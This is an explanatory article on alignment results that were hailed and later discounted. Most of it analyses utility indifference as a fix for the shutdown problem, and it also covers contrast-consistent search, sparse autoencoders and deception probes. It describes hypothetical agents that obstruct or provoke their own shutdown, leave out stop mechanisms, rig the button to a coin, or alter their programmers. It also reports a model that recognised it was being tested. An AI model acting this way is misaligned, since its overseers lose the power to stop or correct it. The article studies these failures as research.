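# Alignment results hailed as advances and later discounted

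## What does it mean for a result to be hailed and later discounted?

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems behave as the people who build and run them intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, gives a common definition that covers a system's goals, values and behaviour. According to the report, current research mostly deals with behaviour alone, because nobody yet understands well what goals or values today's systems have, if they have any. An alignment problem is a way for a system to go against its makers' intentions that nobody knows how to prevent in general. Some problems are familiar from everyday use, such as a chatbot trained on users' approval that may learn to pander to their opinions. Others concern more capable systems, such as how to build a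 useful agent that lets its operators switch it off.

Several alignment results first impressed the field and then lost much of their standing. *Hailed* means that researchers or the press received a result as real progress on an alignment problem, whatever its authors claimed for it. *Discounted* means that people later judged the result, on argument or evidence, to be a smaller advance than it had seemed, even if no one had refuted it.

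Three cases matter most. Utility indifference adds a compensating term to an agent's goal so that its expected utility is the same whether or not someone presses its off switch. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a 2022 method, searches inside a language model, without labelled examples, for whatever separates statements the model represents as true from those it represents as false. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that reconstructs a model's internal activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry stands for something a person can name.

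### Progress without a ground truth

A ground truth is a correct answer established independently of the method under test. Research on capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do, usually has one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how a capabilities researcher trains a model, scores it on a benchmark, adjusts the training and repeats. Alignment researchers need to know whether a system in real use takes harmful actions that nobody intended, but no one can safely release a possibly dangerous system to find out. They therefore measure proxies, such as answers to honesty tests or the behaviour of a weaker and safer model. Experts have to judge how much a proxy reveals about behaviour in real use, and they may disagree. Bowkis and colleagues worry that reviewers may also share the same biases, in which case their agreement proves little.

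A proxy can fail without any visible sign. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his research team's change of direction, Nanda recounts that when the AI company Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the model scored 0% misaligned. It was also much better than earlier models at recognising when it was being tested, so the score gave little indication of how it would behave with real users.

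*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) compares alignment research with the design of model architectures. People who design architectures have a number they trust, which is how well a model predicts text after a given amount of training, and a design that improves it counts as progress. Marks writes that an alignment project gets "one bit of supervision", which is how well people receive the paper. If Marks is even roughly right, a warm reception determines what people work on next.

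Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that good scientists judge their own work by how well it predicts the world, whatever their peers think, and that a bad metric is worse than none because it leads people astray. Marks agreed about bad metrics but thought his own proposal could become a good one. Ngo's point seems sound for questions an experiment can settle, but it helps less when people dispute whether the experiment bears on alignment at all.

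A partial solution is to train a model to have a known flaw, which provides ground truth, and then see whether an auditing method finds it. Marks estimates that one such model took 8 to 12 months of full-time work, and he warns that methods validated only on planted flaws may do much worse on natural ones. Other positive results carry a similar caveat. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten kinds of failure, but it lists as a limitation that its tests are only proxies for misalignment in real use.

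### Activations, probes, baselines and sanity checks

Much of the evidence in later disputes comes from inside neural networks. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, its *activations*, which it transforms layer by layer. The largest model in Kumar (2026), *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, has 62 layers, each with a list of 5,376 numbers for every piece of text. In the Claude episode, Anthropic's team recorded the activations for a prompt like "you're in a test" and for one like "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted one list from the other. The difference served as a rough marker of test recognition. By subtracting it from the model's activations, the team could apparently suppress that recognition and go back to measuring misalignment.

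A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations. It computes a weighted sum,

$$s = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b,$$

where the $h$'s are the activations and the $w$'s and $b$ are numbers that the probe learns from labelled examples. Suppose that a model had only two activations and a probe had learned the weights 1 and −2, with $b = 0$. Activations of (3, 1) would then score 1, which the probe reads as "true", and activations of (1, 2) would score −3, which it reads as "false". Training adjusts the weights until as many examples as possible fall on the right side of zero. The language model itself stays frozen throughout, as *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage with probes, specifies. A good score shows that the information is there to be read. It does not show that the model makes any use of it.

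Kumar trained probes on a model's honest and deceptive answers to 1,000 factual questions. The model was instructed to answer either honestly or falsely. He scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, where random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The probes reached at least 0.998.

Whether 0.998 is impressive depends on the *baseline*, the simpler existing method that a new method has to beat on the same task. Kumar's baseline was a classifier that used only the words of the answer. On a mid-sized model it scored about 0.55 where the probe scored 0.998, so reading the activations helped a great deal in this case. If the word-based classifier had scored 0.99, the same probe result would have shown little benefit from reading them.

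A *sanity check* reruns a test on random or meaningless material, where a sound method should fail. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a well-known sanity check in neuroscience, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Because of flawed statistics, the standard analyses of the time identified brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions.

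Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran a similar test on a popular family of tools for image classifiers. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to the network's decision. The researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the top layer and working down, and redrew the maps at each stage. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so there was no real connection between picture and label to learn. The maps from two of the methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, changed as they should. Guided Backpropagation produced the same maps no matter how much of the network they had randomized. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without any access to the network.

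Researchers had trusted the maps because they looked right. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that relying on intuition had already led to "illusory progress" in the study of neural networks' inner workings. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the same field, researchers still often validate their methods by intuitive plausibility rather than rigorous testing. The Singapore report finds it unclear how far the newer methods can compete with simple baselines.

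### Four ways for a result to shrink

"It turned out to be less than we thought" can mean quite different things.

- The claim is false. People took Guided Backpropagation's maps to show what a network had learned, and Adebayo and colleagues got the same maps from a network that had learned nothing.
- The claim is true, but a simpler method does as well or better. SAEs can detect a concept that researchers already have in mind, but Nanda's team found that linear probes beat them at it.
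- The claim is true only in a narrower setting. Kumar's near-perfect probes for the largest model fell to chance when it gave its answers in an unfamiliar style, such as pirate talk or mock Shakespeare.
- The claim is true, but the difficulty has moved elsewhere. If an AI agent picks out the few papers that matter, its overseers no longer have to combine a mass of overlapping evidence, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that they must now trust the agent's choice.

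What remains of a discounted result varies. When a simpler method does better, only the new method is discounted, and the original problem may be closer to solved than anyone thought. A result that proved narrow can sometimes be broadened again. Kumar retrained his probes on answers in four of his eight styles and tested them on the other four. They got average scores of 0.979 and 0.983 for the two models he tried, which suggests that the collapse had more to do with the training data than with the probes themselves. But the retraining only fixed the problem with style. A probe trained on the factual questions scored 0.147 on a different kind of deception in the largest model, much worse than guessing. High scores are easy to get when training and test data match. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of ten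 datasets.

In *relocated difficulty*, the last item on the list, the hard part of a problem reappears in an assumption or component that the proposal takes as given. This is probably the hardest kind of shrinkage to spot, because it can occur even when no experiment fails and every step of the reasoning is valid. Bowkis and colleagues give another example, in which nobody can reliably judge whether an AI agent does good research on honesty. Developers could train the agent on an easier task, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over. But the agent then learns only what those tests measure, and if they don't measure honesty reliably, the original problem remains.

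Moving a difficulty elsewhere can still be useful. Some schemes for supervising AI split a question that humans judge badly into smaller ones, some of which will also call for judgement. Bowkis and colleagues accept this and say that the split helps as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. We therefore need to find out whether moving a difficulty makes it more tractable, which they regard as an open question for alignment research.

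### Claim, reception and evidence

What researchers claim, how others receive it and what the evidence supports can all differ, so researchers can be blamed for a claim that only their readers made. Kumar's claim about his probes, for example, is fairly modest. He notes that all existing benchmarks of this kind, including his own, instruct the model to deceive, and he leaves open whether the findings carry over to unprompted deception. A reader who remembers only the figure of 0.998 might well conclude that the probes detect lies. But in 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples the model had given the correct answer, and the probes flagged these just as reliably as the real falsehoods. They were evidently detecting the model's state after an instruction to lie, whether or not it then lied. Kumar allows that this state could be an intention to deceive or merely an effect of that kind of prompt.

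*Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a 2024 audit in which Ren and colleagues compared claims about AI safety with the evidence behind them across a set of benchmarks. Showing how a result was received requires separate evidence, which comes in roughly three kinds.

Press coverage is the easiest evidence of acclaim to find, but it is the least informative about what specialists thought. A change in what researchers work on is better evidence, because they have to give up other work. Neel Nanda says that his team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and that he doubts he learned much in the first half of that year. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish and discuss work, had often heard people describe contrast-consistent search (CCS) as one of the biggest advances of recent years. The commenter also knew of dozens of people who had wanted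 to start research in that direction. This is one person's impression, though a fairly specific one.

The third sort is a stated credence, the numerical probability a researcher gives to a view. The comment on CCS appeared under a post by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had been keen to apply the method but had come to doubt it. They polled themselves and gave a probability of more than 95% to the view that CCS was unlikely to be directly helpful for alignment, and 70% to the same view of similar methods in general. Numbers like these let a later reader check who was right. But the post describes their earlier enthusiasm only as "pretty excited", so nobody can say exactly how far their confidence fell.

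## Why did utility indifference look like a shutdown solution, and where does it fail?

Utility indifference is the oldest of the three main cases, and all the work on it has been theoretical. It comes from research that models an AI system as an expected utility maximiser. A *utility function* gives every possible outcome a number, and a maximiser takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average. The model is a simplification, but it lets researchers calculate exactly what an agent has an incentive to do.

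### The shutdown problem

An agent whose only goal is to make paperclips has a reason to resist shutdown even if it places no value on its own survival, because it expects to make fewer paperclips once it is off. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, points out that an agent able to edit its own code will remove a shutdown routine written by its programmers if it can foresee that the routine would lead to fewer paperclips.

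Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues tried to design an agent without that incentive in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. Such an agent must not deceive or manipulate the programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and any new agents it builds must be corrigible too. The *shutdown problem* is a small version of this, with a single button that should make the agent stop. The researchers wanted a model simple enough to prove things about, and did not expect anyone to use these methods to fit real machines with such buttons.

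"Corrigibility" rejects two shortcuts at the outset. The first is to penalise the agent for deceiving its programmers or blocking the shutdown button. The agent would still gain from deception, so it would search for forms that the penalty's definition had missed. The second is to make the agent uncertain about its goal. An agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whatever that turns out to be, may study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it drugging people.

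The model has three steps. The agent takes a first action, $a_1$. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally it takes a second action, $a_2$. The programmers have two utility functions to work with: $U_N$, a first and possibly flawed attempt to write down their normal goals, and $U_S$, which rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into one function $U$ that meets five desiderata:

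1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises $U_N$.

### Why simply joining the two goals fails

The obvious combination uses $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S$ if somebody does. If $U_S$ gives a fixed reward for shutting down and less for anything else, the programmers have the problem of choosing the reward's size.

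A hypothetical agent can gain 100 units of utility by working normally, with a 50% chance that someone presses the button. It can give up 5 units to obstruct the button, which lowers the chance to 10%, or to provoke the programmers, which raises it to 90%.

| First action | Chance of a press | Utility if nobody presses | Expected utility if shutdown is worth 10 | Expected utility if shutdown is worth 200 |
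|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 0.5 | 100 | 55 | 150 |
| Obstruct the button | 0.1 | 95 | 86.5 | 105.5 |
| Provoke a press | 0.9 | 95 | 18.5 | 189.5 |

With a reward of 10 the agent obstructs the button, and with a reward of 200 it provokes a press. Theorems 1 and 2 of Soares and colleagues generalize these results. For any action that carries a penalty but makes a press less likely, there is a reward threshold below which the agent prefers that action to working normally. If the action instead makes a press more likely, the agent prefers it when the reward is above some threshold. In this example the thresholds are 88.75 and 101.25. A reward between them is safe, but the gap narrows as the penalty for manipulation shrinks, and with no penalty only a reward of exactly 100 would be safe.

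Setting the reward for shutdown too high may be dangerous. The programmers installed the button to stop an agent that behaves badly, so an agent that can't reach the button can get it pressed by behaving badly on purpose.

These results are not specific to shutdown. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an explanatory post about the 2015 paper, derives them from casino gambles. A gambler who cares only about average winnings will give up some money to make the larger of two prizes more likely. If the prizes are equal, changing the odds gains the gambler nothing, which suggests making shutdown worth exactly as much as carrying on.

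But programmers can't fix the shutdown payment in advance, because they don't know how much utility the agent will be able to get, and the amount changes as it works. To keep the agent indifferent, the payment has to change with that amount. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. Carrying on is now worth much more to it than shutting down, so it has a reason to protect itself. The guide illustrates the problem with two boxes. The blue box holds $100 if a hidden coin shows heads and nothing if it shows tails, while the red box holds $50. The player gets the red box if anyone presses a button, and the blue box otherwise. The player is indifferent until the coin is revealed, then wants the button pressed if it shows tails and wants to keep anyone from pressing it if it shows heads.

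### Armstrong's compensating term

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, had already described a utility adjustment of this kind. In his technical report *Utility indifference* (2010), he imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of defection. A very intelligent AI would plan for this and take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before doing anything suspicious. If it valued destruction exactly as much as successful defection, it would have no reason to do so. Its simplest plan would leave the detonator alone, and the person could still use it.

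Setting the two values equal by hand would require knowing the utility of defection. Anyone who knew that, Armstrong remarks, would want to set it to zero or minus infinity and be done. So he makes the AI indifferent to something easier to define, namely a chance event $X$, such as a quantum measurement, wired in between the button and the explosives. If $X = 1$, which the designers make very likely, the explosives go off. If $X = 0$, they fail. Take all the possible worlds that share one history up to the moment of $X$, and call those with an explosion $E_1$ and those without $E_0$. Armstrong leaves the AI's utility $u$ alone everywhere except in the worlds with an explosion, where he replaces it with

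$$v = u - U(E_1) + U(E_0).$$

Here $U(E_1)$ and $U(E_0)$ are the average utilities in the two groups. Subtracting $U(E_1)$ and adding $U(E_0)$ gives both groups the same average, so the AI neither gains nor loses when the probability of an explosion changes.

The averages have to be taken separately for each history, for much the same reason that the red box needed topping up. In a discussion under his forum post *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, Armstrong gave the example of an AI that may or may not have a backup copy. It values every outcome at 2, except an explosion without a backup, which it values at 0. Averaged over both possibilities, an explosion is worth 1 and survival 2, so a single correction would add 1 to each world with an explosion. If the AI then learns that it has no backup, the explosion is worth 0 + 1 = 1 to it and survival is still worth 2, so it is no longer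 indifferent. A separate correction for the history without a backup would have added 2, making the two outcomes equal.

The method was attractive because it works on any $u$, even one too complicated for its makers to follow, provided they can access and modify it. It also leaves the AI's beliefs alone. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) objects to the occasional suggestion of convincing the AI that nobody would ever push the button, because "the button would never be pushed" is hard to define and planting a falsehood in a potential superintelligence could have unpredictable results. With his correction, the AI knows that the explosives will almost certainly work but behaves as if they couldn't.

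### The 2015 construction

Soares and colleagues adapted the idea to their three-step model. Where Armstrong's report had one utility function and a chance event, they had two utility functions and made the agent indifferent to the button press itself:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button,} \\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody presses it,} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed};\, a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed};\, a_1].$$

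The first expectation is the agent's average normal utility after the first action $a_1$ in the cases where nobody presses the button. The second is its average shutdown utility after the same action in the cases where somebody does. The compensation $f$ is therefore the difference between them.

The effect follows in two lines. In the pressed case the agent expects

$$E[U_S \mid \text{pressed};\, a_1] + f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed};\, a_1],$$

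because the two $U_S$ terms cancel. In the unpressed case it expects the same quantity by definition. If $p$ is the chance of a press, its overall expectation is

$$E[U;\, a_1] = (1-p)\,E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed};\, a_1] + p\,E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed};\, a_1] = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed};\, a_1],$$

and $p$ has dropped out. In the earlier example, working normally is now worth 100, and obstructing the button or provoking a press is worth 95, whatever each does to the chance of a press. The agent works normally.

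Theorem 3 shows that an agent that sees someone press the button acts as a pure $U_S$ maximiser would, and so shuts down. The compensation depends only on the first action, which the agent has already taken, so it adds the same amount to every remaining option and can't affect the choice between them. (For the same reason the definition isn't circular: the agent's choice after a press doesn't depend on $f$, so $f$ can depend on that choice.) Theorem 4 shows that the agent ranks its first actions by $E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed};\, a_1]$ alone, so it won't give up any normal utility merely to change the chance of a press. Theorem 5 shows that its first action is exactly that of a $U_N$ maximiser who believes that nobody will press the button, and that it goes on maximising $U_N$ if nobody does.

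Utility indifference looked like a solution because the agent shuts down on command and works normally until then, and nobody has to guess the right reward in advance. Longer scenarios require a separate value of $f$ for every partial history, which complicates the method but doesn't undermine it. The method fails because, by Theorem 5, the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button, so it doesn't prepare for the case in which somebody does.

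### The agent pays nothing to keep shutdown working

Soares and colleagues imagine the agent starting a construction project. It has to write the software that will control the heavy machinery, and it can make the machines halt safely when someone presses the button. Suppose leaving out this feature saves a little effort, which adds 0.01 to normal utility, while machinery that keeps running after a press lowers shutdown utility by 1,000.

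| Software | Normal utility if nobody presses | Shutdown utility if somebody presses | Compensation $f$ | Total if somebody presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 10 | 0 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 |
| Ignores the button | 10.01 | −1,000 | 10.01 + 1,000 = 1,010.01 | 10.01 |

The agent writes the software that ignores the button because it comes out 0.01 ahead whether or not anybody presses. If somebody does, the compensation has grown by enough to cover the whole loss of 1,000. It would cover a loss of any size, so by Theorem 6 the agent takes whichever action is better in normal utility, however small the advantage and however much worse the action is for shutdown.

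The guide compares the problem to a casino game in which an attendant asks a player to divide $100 between a red box and a blue one, and a coin decides which box the player gets. The attendant promises to adjust the blue box to match the red one, so the player puts all the money in the red box, since anything in the blue box is wasted. An indifferent agent treats the case where its shutdown button is pressed like the blue box. In the guide's other example, an agent coordinating drones won't give up any normal utility to make sure they land safely after a press instead of falling out of the sky.

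The agent has no incentive to disable its own off switch. If software with a shutdown mechanism took the same resources to build as software without one, the agent would have no preference between them. But writing and testing the mechanism takes some time and computing power, and even a tiny amount is enough to make the agent leave it out. The same holds when the agent acquires new hardware, starts new processes or rewrites its own code. Over a long working life, it would presumably leave the mechanism out many times, each time to save a little time or computing power.

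A better formula for $f$ would not help, because the fifth desideratum, read strictly, conflicts with the fourth. A true $U_N$ maximiser would take the extra 0.01, so an agent that behaves exactly like one until somebody presses the button must take it too. But an agent that put preserving its shutdown behaviour above everything else would also be flawed, since it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Somebody has to decide how much ordinary work an agent should sacrifice to stay stoppable, because the desiderata do not specify it.

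Arbital describes the same fault in an earlier version of the compensating term, written $\theta$, which equals the best utility the agent expects under its normal goal minus the best it expects under its shutdown goal. (Arbital traces this version to Armstrong's 2010 report, although the report contains no separate shutdown goal.) Suppose the two figures are 10 and 0, so $\theta$ is 10. The agent is considering a step that would wreck its ability to shut down and lower the second figure to −1,000. If the agent expects $\theta$ to be recalculated, it will rise to 1,010 and the agent loses nothing by the damage. If the agent judges the future by today's $\theta$, it will disapprove of its later self, which will use a different one. Arbital draws the moral "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function" and credits the argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, both co-authors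 of the 2015 paper.

Armstrong accepted much of this. In a 2015 paper, he applies indifference to an agent that changes from one goal to another, and concedes that the agent will give up anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain now. He calls this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", since indifference requires it, but allows that it may be undesirable. He also notes that an indifferent agent might dismantle the button if it needed the raw materials. Soares and colleagues, also writing in 2015, don't quite agree with him on how far his version shares this fault. They write that it avoids the fault, whereas he cites them for the worry that an agent might not preserve the machinery for updating its values, or might build subagents without it, and thinks a small tweak may resolve the problem.

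### Managing the news

The other failure concerns the shutdown button, which Theorem 4 had seemed to protect. Suppose $U_N$ gives the agent 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can just watch the coin, or it can first build a tiny arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

The agent values each action at $E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}]$. If it only watches, the cases in which nobody presses the button are half heads and half tails, and the value is

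$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5.$$

If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, and the value is

$$1 \times 10 + 0 \times 0 = 10.$$

So the agent builds the arm, which presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The coin still lands tails half the time, but when the agent then shuts down, the compensation raises its expected utility to 10, the same as for heads.

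Theorem 4 doesn't prevent this because it covers only attempts to change *how often* the button gets pressed, and the arm also changes *in which cases* it gets pressed. Moving all the tails into the pressed case improves the average of the unpressed cases, and the compensation rises with that average. Unlike with the guide's boxes, this compensation is up to date and exactly what the formula requires.

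The same calculation works beyond the coin and the small arm, however unlikely the good outcome is, so the agent could take wild gambles and arrange for its own shutdown in all but the best cases. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit itself to doing damage whenever things went badly, so that the programmers would press the button. The agent would also remove an arm that pressed the button on *heads*, because that arm would lower its expected utility. Soares and colleagues point out that the programmers might be such an arm. If they tended to shut the agent down whenever it received very good news as measured by $U_N$, the agent would have an incentive to change the programmers. Since $U_N$ may be flawed, the programmers might most need the button at those moments.

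A commenter had raised a similar objection under Armstrong's forum post. Someone indifferent to dying could buy a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of gaining 99 and a 99% chance of losing 1, which is worth nothing on average. If the buyer commits to dying on a loss, the buyer survives only by winning, so indifference values the plan at 99. Armstrong replied that his method made an agent indifferent only to the chance event $X$, and only between worlds with the same history up to that point. By the time $X$ happens, the ticket has already lost in both worlds, so death is worth no more than survival with a losing ticket. The commenter agreed and withdrew the objection.

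Armstrong's reply seems right for his own set-up, which relies on a quantum event whose probability the agent can't tamper with. The 2015 construction gave up that protection by relying on a button press, which depends on people and on anything the agent may build, so the agent can make it depend on a coin flip. However, Soares and colleagues object that Armstrong's version still makes agents act as if they held false beliefs, and so take bad gambles.

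An agent can have this problem even without a compensation term. Arbital describes one that gives its normal goal a weight of 75% and its shutdown goal 25%, whatever the real chance of a button press. In the example, an asteroid is 99% likely to hit the Earth, and the agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. The Earth is then safe in every case where the button isn't pressed. Those cases keep their 75% weight, so the agent behaves as if its commitment could push the asteroid off course.

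Soares and colleagues thought this failure might be easier to repair than the one with the machinery. They compared it to a problem with evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that you had taken them. Critics accuse that theory of "managing the news" in the same way. A repair might replace "given that nobody pressed the button" with "if nobody were to press it", so that tying the button to the coin would no longer make heads look more likely. They left the details to later work.

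### The missing definition of shutdown

All of these calculations take $U_S$ as given, but nobody had written such a function. Soares and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic in a footnote and return to it near the end of their paper. For a program on a single computer that has had little effect on the outside world, shutting down could mean saving its state to disk and cutting the power. But an agent halfway through constructing a building may endanger people nearby if it stops controlling the machinery at once. If it first takes down what it has built, parts of the agent must stay active for hours or days. An agent told to dispose of dangerous materials could also follow the wording of its instructions while defeating their purpose.

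Even a perfect rule for switching from $U_N$ to $U_S$ would only hand control to a second goal, which the programmers would still have to specify correctly. The 2015 paper acknowledges this, and isolating the switch is a reasonable way to make a hard problem smaller. Arbital also isolates the switch and treats defining a good shutdown goal as the other half of the job.

A commenter on the Arbital page doubted that indifference addressed the right problem and called it treating the symptoms. Researchers had wanted corrigible agents to have a kind of intellectual humility, an understanding that their goals might be wrong, but an indifferent agent lacks this. It pursues a flawed $U_N$ with full confidence until somebody presses the button, and it accepts shutdown only because the compensation leaves it nothing to gain by resisting.

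### How far was it hailed?

The record of acclaim is thin. *Hailed* fits this case less well than it fits CCS or SAEs.

Armstrong himself made the boldest claim for the method, writing in the abstract of his 2015 paper that it "poses and solves" an issue that, to his knowledge, nobody had formally addressed. That issue is narrower than shutdown: agents that learn their values may try to influence what they learn. In the body of the paper, he calls his agent a partial solution. The *Utility indifference* entry in the LessWrong Wiki, a community encyclopedia, introduced the idea as "a type of defense against an AI becoming unfriendly", which a newcomer could easily have taken to mean a working defence.

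Readers who discussed the idea were mostly cautious. One commenter on Armstrong's forum post complained that he had assumed away the main difficulty, knowing the AI's utility function. Another argued that an AI indifferent to the explosives would still pretend to cooperate until it could overcome every other human countermeasure, so the explosives would make little difference. Armstrong answered, "Little difference - but maybe some." The commenter concluded that it was a potentially useful idea to keep in mind.

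In a later thread, *Utility indifference 2010 by FHI researcher*, one reader predicted that the hard part would be getting the AI to extend the mechanism to the successors it builds. Armstrong replied that an agent indifferent to its own destruction had no reason to build successors that cared about theirs. Theorem 6 later showed that this isn't enough, because the agent also has no reason to use resources to make them stoppable. The same reader worried about giving such an AI control of unstable nuclear reactors, since it would plan as if the explosives were duds. Armstrong agreed and wrote that the method was "nothing like a complete solution".

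The 2015 paper did not claim a solution either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where three of the four authors worked, announced it in *New paper* (2014) as the description of a new problem area. The abstract calls the shutdown problem "wide-open", and the paper, which the method's inventor co-wrote, presents both the construction and its failures. There is little evidence that many readers overrated utility indifference, though someone who stopped at Theorem 5 could have.

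The shutdown problem is still open. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) presents it to decision theorists as an unsolved puzzle and proves three theorems, which suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, even when they have to give something up to do so. The press has reported that researchers solved the off switch, but according to Arbital those stories were about a separate result on "interruptible" learning agents, and neither of its two authors, one of whom was Armstrong, had claimed to have solved the problem.

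## Has the indifference method been repaired since 2015?

Researchers have largely repaired one of the two failures. They can now describe an agent that gains nothing by making its shutdown button depend on a coin flip. The other failure, that an indifferent agent has no incentive to keep shutdown working, goes away only if the agent values what happens after the button is pressed, and someone must then decide how much it should value that.

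### Setting the button instead of observing it

In the coin example, the agent valued the button-pressing arm at 10 because, with the arm, the button stayed unpressed only when the coin landed heads.

The repair uses a causal expectation. The expression do(not pressed) means that we set the button to "unpressed" in the agent's model of the world, cut its connection to the arm, and leave everything else alone. The coin then lands tails half the time, arm or no arm:

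$$E[U_N \mid \text{do(not pressed)};\, \text{arm}] = 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5.$$

Just watching the coin is also worth 5, so the agent gains nothing from the arm and has a reason not to build it if doing so takes any effort or resources.

Putting this expectation into the 2015 formula for the compensation is not enough. If shutdown is worth 0, the compensation becomes 5. An agent with the arm then gets 10 after heads and 5 after tails, an average of 7.5, which is still more than 5. The designers must either rank whole actions by the causal expectation or calculate the compensation after the coin has landed. With the second option, the compensation after tails is 0, because the normal goal can then yield only 0, and the arm is worth 5 again. This option is close to Armstrong's original rule of a separate correction for every history.

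The first option is called causal indifference. As Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set it out, crediting Taylor (2016), the agent maximises

$$E[U_N \mid \text{do(not pressed)}] + E[U_S \mid \text{do(pressed)}].$$

The second term also makes the agent write software for the construction machinery that obeys the button, because that software scores 10 + 0 = 10, while software that ignores the button scores 10.01 − 1,000 = −989.99. But this result depends on the choice to weight the two cases equally. If the pressed case had a weight of one in a million, the loss of 1,000 would count for only 0.001, and the agent would go back to writing software that ignores the button, which saves 0.01.

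### Armstrong's later versions

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, extended the method beyond shutdown. Their example is a robot at a concert that hands out wristbands to adults at the door and later serves drinks to people wearing them. It loses 1 point each time it asks for ID or a human catches it making a mistake, and gains 1 point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Humans check 1% of visitors. Half the visitors are adults, and the robot can tell by looks whether someone is an adult two times in three. It gives everyone a wristband, because that earns 0.99 points per visitor, compared with about 0.50 for going by looks.

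One of their remedies rewards the robot according to whether the visitor *would* have a wristband if the robot always asked for ID. That depends only on the visitor's age, which the robot can't change. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. But Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that this doesn't help when people want to control the agent through the actual event, as with a shutdown button, which has to work when someone really presses it.

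For real switches, they use a corrective reward. At the switch, the agent receives a reward equal to the most value it could have expected from its old goal, minus the value it expects from the new one. They prove that the agent pursues the old goal optimally until the switch and the new goal optimally afterwards. They also concede that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the correction, and suggest leaving a small fraction of the new goal's value uncancelled to make the correction more stable.

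An agent might also tamper with the estimates behind its compensation. Suppose it expects 10 from its normal goal and 0 from shutdown, and knows its shutdown button will be pressed. If it rewires itself to expect 100 from the normal goal, its compensation rises from 10 to 100. Armstrong's answer, double indifference, adds a second correction whenever the agent changes how it makes estimates. This cancels the change's effect on future compensation but still lets the agent benefit from better forecasts. He then found that the second correction is always zero if the agent's future estimates agree, on average, with its present ones, so ordinary indifference already works in that case. He left open whether the sums involved converge in general.

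### Holtman's car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) makes the most ambitious claim of a repair, that his agent satisfies all five of the 2015 desiderata. He simulated an agent in charge of a car factory. Each petrol car adds 2 to the agent's utility until people press a button and subtracts 2 afterwards, while each electric car always adds 1. People press the button after the sixth step, but the agent can give up one car in ten to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without a correction, the agent lobbied for delay whenever lobbying had any effect. With Holtman's correction, which calculates the compensation from the state of the world when the button is pressed, the agent built petrol cars for six steps and then switched to electric ones.

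Holtman also simulated the coin and the arm. The gamble either doubles one step's production or reduces it to nothing, and the arm presses the button if the agent loses. An agent with the 2015 correction gambled at every probability of winning he tested, including the lowest, 30%. Holtman's own agent refused to gamble below 50%, was indifferent at 50% and gambled above that. It still built the arm when it gambled, because building one used no resources, and Holtman counts this as a failure of the third desideratum. He proposes making arms take many resources to build and letting the agent take the same gamble without one.

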